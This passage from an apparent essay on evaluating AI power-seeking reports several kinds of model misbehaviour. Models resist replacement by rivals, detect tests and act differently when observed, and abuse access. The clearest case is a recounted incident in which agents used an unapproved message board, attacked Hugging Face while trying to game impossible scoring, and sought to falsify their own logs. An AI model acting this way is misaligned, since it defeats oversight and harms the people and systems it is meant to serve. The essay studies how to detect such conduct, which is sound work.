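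The hidden instruction lets the developer use the assistant for the developer's own ends. A tester who examined the model without the instruction would find nothing wrong, so the test has to use the product as the council receives it. Swapping in a rival's system reveals a bias but can't show whose bias it is. To find that out, the tester needs to see the instructions, or at least compare the assistant with the same model under instructions the tester wrote. If the developer trained the rule into the model instead, there is no instruction to remove, and the fourth row of the table doesn't help.

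The assistant itself seeks power only under the third explanation. The developer would still be responsible, since the motive presumably came from training, and so would the council if it had ignored warnings. Real results probably won't separate the explanations this clearly. In Migliarini and colleagues' test with real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although Claude had the stronger scores. A model that favors its developer's other systems in this way might protect them about as much as itself, and the third row would then no longer distinguish the model's own motive from the developer's.

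### When the model recognizes the test

All of these designs assume that the assistant treats the invented council as it would a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the scores don't measure whether they wonder about it unprompted.

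A test can become much weaker even if the assistant recognizes it only some of the time. Suppose the assistant would list the check on 80 percent of real agendas when it has a stake and 90 percent when it doesn't. If it recognizes four tests in five and behaves impartially in those, it will list the check in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 percent of test trials with a stake. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, so the tester needs about 3,800 trials with a stake and 3,800 without, instead of 200 of each.

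The problem is worse if one version of the test is easier to recognize than the other. A letter about the assistant's own conduct may seem more like a trap than a letter about a rival's. Suppose an assistant with no self-interest lists the check 95 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 85 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of trials with a stake and 40 percent of trials without one, it will list the check in 93 percent of trials with a stake and 89 percent of those without. That 4-point difference would be enough to hide a real bias of the same size in the other direction.

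Models may also behave worse in a test because they conclude that nothing they do there has consequences. But in several experiments, awareness of being tested has made them look better. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehavior, and adding thoughts about being tested reduced it. Betley and colleagues found that a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced bias on average in the donation experiment. A similar note in Migliarini and colleagues' test lowered one reasoning model's rate of self-preserving reversals from 33 to 20 percent. However, the original rate had varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance, and the note didn't lower the rate for the version without extended reasoning.

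Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only a little. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but it treats the count as a lower bound because a model can be aware without saying so. It also cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to make it less likely to express such awareness. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Such alterations are a useful check, though they might affect more than awareness.

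For the council, the tester can show both versions of the letters to the same model in a separate session, ask whether each looks like a test, and rewrite them until they seem equally real. Mixing invented letters into the council's real mail would be even more convincing. If the assistant recognizes the test and treats letters about itself impartially, the tester has learned little about its motives. A bias that persists when the assistant probably knows it is being watched is more informative, but the assistant may still be doing what it thinks the test calls for.

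## The case for and against testing beyond resources

Tests that an assistant can't recognize, with enough trials to reveal its motives, would cost far more than checking whether it copied a password. The argument for running them anyway has four premises:

1. AI systems could gain lasting control over outcomes through agendas and preferences, without unusual resources.
2. Present tests would miss this.
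3. Wider tests would measure it well enough to act on.
4. What evaluators learned would be worth the cost.

The argument needs all four, and each faces a serious objection.

### Control without unusual resources

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. According to the paper, these institutions serve people as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions depend on people's work. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output.

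If AI systems replace human workers, this dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Competition eventually pushes out anyone who refuses to replace workers with AI.

A town council might let its AI assistant draft agendas because a clerk costs more, then let it handle the mail, then stop employing clerks. Ten years later, nobody in the town hall would know how to run a meeting without it. This could happen even if the assistant never sought it and had only the access the council gave it.

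This is a good reason to doubt that counting unauthorized access would detect a loss of control. It is a weaker reason to test models for other kinds of power-seeking, because none of the models in this story has to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. An evaluator would have to examine the council instead, perhaps by checking each year whether it could still hold a meeting without help.

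One can also object that control doesn't last without resources. The council can switch the assistant off as long as it pays for the assistant's computing, however cleverly the assistant drafts agendas. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they describe disempowered people as unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it. He warns that the argument can slide from power *to* into power *over*. Illegitimate power *over* someone always has a loser, but a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients also gain. People's losses therefore depend on how AI systems get their power *to* achieve things and how they use it. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss:

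- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization.

An assistant that hid every motion about itself could dominate the council in this sense while everyone in town still lived well. Incapacitating and disenfranchising people on a large scale requires much more. Bales thinks these outcomes are most plausible if AI systems have goals that span long periods and vast areas, since a system with a modest goal has little reason to take everything.

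AI systems would also have little reason to control people directly unless they still needed human labor or feared human interference. Very weak systems couldn't control people, very strong ones might have no reason to, and those in between might find trade safer than force. Bales considers existing arguments for the most extreme outcomes speculative and treats acquiring resources as a typical route to power. An evaluator who worried only about a global takeover could therefore reasonably focus on resources.

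But influence can also bring resources. In the earlier budget example, the assistant raised its computing budget from $20,000 to $79,000 by making a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The council authorized the full amount, so a test for excess access would find nothing. Bales adds, citing Lukes, that AI systems could influence civilization indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. The first premise is therefore plausible for a council or a company, where people already supply the resources, but speculative for humanity as a whole.

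### What developers already have to test

A skeptic can accept all this and reply that developers already test for manipulation, under that name. European rules go furthest here. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers providers of the models that pose the greatest risks. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

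The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* says that companies that sign commit to running model evaluations for each risk they identify, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reporting to the EU's AI Office before they put the model on the market. The methods seem unsettled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a taskforce of signatories that was still discussing how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

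Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. It classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model. A separate threshold for misaligned models depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. A model that steered people for its own ends might cross this second threshold, but being persuasive wouldn't be enough. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

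OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI instead handles persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. But the framework's list of capabilities for further research includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. The framework therefore covers resources much better than influence over people.

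OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need a response from society as a whole. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility. He has a point, because society can't respond to an ability that nobody has measured. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) promised changes to the framework, but these concerned security, monitoring and alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework in September to classify its model Astra.

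So the skeptic is partly right. Where developers test for manipulation, they cover some of the third face and perhaps some of the first. The DeepMind experiments with Gemini are a serious example. But Akbulut and colleagues, who ran them, distinguish manipulation from nudging, which changes how options are arranged. By their definition, an assistant that left the clerk's check off the agenda, or put it last, might not have manipulated anyone. And because the EU rules define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful results, as they also note, residents who happily stop wanting a check may have no harm to report.

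Some effects of AI don't appear in any single output. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, give the example of a public consultation in which every participant is a real person but AI writes most of the comments. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued comment as a sign that someone cared a lot. Now every comment is long and well argued, and a million of them can overwhelm the office that has to read them. Each comment complies with the developer's policies, so a test of individual outputs finds nothing wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore want developers to also test whole institutions, as RAND does with its proposed audits.

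### A rare behavior and an imperfect judge

Better coverage is of little use if the results are mostly false alarms. Suppose a company uses a language model to review 10,000 agendas that its assistant drafted for many councils. In 100 of them, the assistant dropped an item to protect its own position. The model flags 80 percent of those 100 agendas, but also 5 percent of the other 9,900. That gives 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 14 percent of the flags are correct.

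A stricter judge might flag only 1 percent of innocent agendas but catch only half of the bad ones. The table compares the two judges, first with 100 bad agendas and then with 10:

| Bad agendas in 10,000 | Judge | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Lenient (80% and 5%) | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | Strict (50% and 1%) | 50 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
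| 10 | Lenient | 8 | 2 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 10 | Strict | 5 | 5 | about 100 | 4.8% |

A flag from either judge is a poor basis for accusing the assistant of anything. But a test that counted only excess access would miss all of the bad agendas.

Whether to follow up the flags depends on how much harm a missed case would do. With the lenient judge, the company would have to look into about six false alarms for each real case if there were 100 bad agendas, and about 62 if there were 10. This may be too much work for a request that residents can send again next month, but it may be well worth it for a motion to replace the assistant while the council can still do without it.

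Following up on the lenient judge's 575 flags would also take staff about 290 hours, at half an hour per flag. For its most urgent security alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff may be able to find out in half an hour whether a program entered a forbidden server, but they are unlikely to be able to tell whether the assistant dropped a letter out of self-interest or for lack of space.

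Fortunately, an evaluator can learn about the assistant's tendencies without knowing which flags are correct. Suppose the assistant drops an item on 3 percent of agendas when it has a stake and 1 percent when it doesn't. The lenient judge would flag

- with a stake: 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.25 percent
- without a stake: 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75 percent

The false alarms nearly cancel out. The real difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.5, and by the usual standards the evaluator needs about 4,200 agendas in each group, compared with 760 with a perfect judge. The comparison works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake in both groups, so the judge shouldn't know which agendas involved a stake. The third premise therefore holds for comparisons between large groups of agendas, but not for verdicts on individual ones.

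### Stretched concepts and withheld advice

Even accurate tests could do harm if they led developers to treat all influence as suspect. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach, who directs the players without disempowering them because they consent to the direction and benefit from it. An assistant that drafts agendas at the council's request is in much the same position, but that would change if it hid motions about whether to keep using it.

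Training the assistant on a badly chosen score could also make it less useful. Suppose its sound advice on flood defenses raises the share of good proposals the council passes from 55 to 80 percent. Dahl's measure of its influence, M, is then 0.25. If the developer trained the assistant to lower M to 0.05, the easiest way for it to do so would be to give vaguer advice. The council would then pass only 60 percent of the good proposals instead of 80.

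The evaluator can avoid some of this by scoring the difference in M between issues. If M is 0.25 on flood defenses and 0.40 on equally well-supported motions about supervising the assistant, only the extra 0.15 counts against the assistant, so it isn't penalized for good advice on floods. An assistant that never said anything useful would also get a perfect score, so the evaluator has to measure the quality of the advice as well. Akbulut and colleagues offer a further safeguard by separating manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on evidence that holds up when the listener examines it.

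Training against a score can still have side effects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that existing methods for making models safe and agreeable can narrow the range of opinions people express. An assistant that had learned to avoid influencing anyone might say that reasonable people differ on every proposal, even one to repair a failing dam.

The most demanding test of preference shaping described earlier needed 19,600 volunteers, which would cost $980,000 at an assumed $50 each. A single council couldn't afford that, but a developer whose assistant serves 10,000 councils would pay $98 per council. Monitoring models at work is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring its research uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Most developers could probably afford the wider tests, but the money and staff might do more good elsewhere.

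### The July intrusion

Supporters of the narrow view can point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills using tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

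Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR also mentions a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems but did not investigate it.

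These incidents involved unauthorized communication and access, which resource tests look for. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, isolating its research systems more strictly and expanding its monitoring. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". A survey of residents' opinions about clerks would not have helped prevent it. A developer that can't yet keep its agents out of other companies' computers has a strong case for working on that first.

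The record of incidents is biased toward break-ins, though, because a break-in leaves logs and a victim who complains. Suppose AI systems committed ten serious break-ins and ten serious acts of agenda control in a year, and people discovered 90 percent of the break-ins but only 5 percent of the acts of agenda control. On average, the public would hear of nine break-ins a year and one act of agenda control every two years. The absence of agenda control from the news is therefore weak evidence that it isn't happening, though this doesn't show that hidden cases exist.

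The attack also involved influence among the agents themselves. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the message board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, METR found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. Deciding what others work on resembles agenda control, although the others here were programs, not people. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which could have kept evidence from their overseers. Counting access would have been enough to flag the attack, but it wouldn't have shown how so many agents came to work together.

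Explaining this was hard even with so much written evidence. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

### Three testing policies

An evaluator could test for resources only, test for all the faces of power under one heading, or run a separate test for each. The choice affects how far a flag can be trusted. Suppose the same company also checks 10,000 server logs, 100 of which show the assistant taking access it didn't need. Because each task has a clear list of permissions, the judge catches 90 of these and wrongly flags only about 10 of the others. Nine in ten of its flags are correct, somewhat more than in the SysAdmin benchmark.

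If the company pools these flags with the lenient judge's flags on agendas, 170 of the 675 flags, or 25 percent, are correct. Staff would have acted at once on an alarm about access, but in the pool it is one of hundreds of doubtful flags.

| Policy | Acts it could detect in the town | Flags that are correct | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources only | The copied password | 90% | Misses the other three acts |
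| All faces under one heading | All four | 25% | Hides what happened and how sure anyone is |
| A separate test for each face, and one for resources | All four | 90% for access, 14% for agendas | Costs the most |

The table leaves out preference shaping, which an evaluator can detect only by comparing groups of people.

Reporting the results under a single heading also makes them hard to use. Suppose one assistant scores 9 out of 10 for taking resources and 0 for both agenda control and preference shaping, while another scores 3 on all three. Both average 3. The council could deal with the first by cutting its permissions, but this would do little about the second, because the council would also have to check its agendas and correct what it has told residents.

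Testing only for resources takes little effort, and the results are clear as long as people describe them accurately. A developer that checks only for excess access and reports "no power-seeking" has claimed too much. Reporting "no unneeded access in 10,000 logs" would be accurate, and the council could tell from it that nobody had looked at the agendas.

If four separate tests each have a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Keeping the overall risk at 5 percent takes about 40 percent more trials in each test. But separate tests let the company treat each result according to how reliable it is. It could suspend an assistant as soon as staff confirmed a flag about access, and ask a clerk to look up the original letters after a flag about an agenda.
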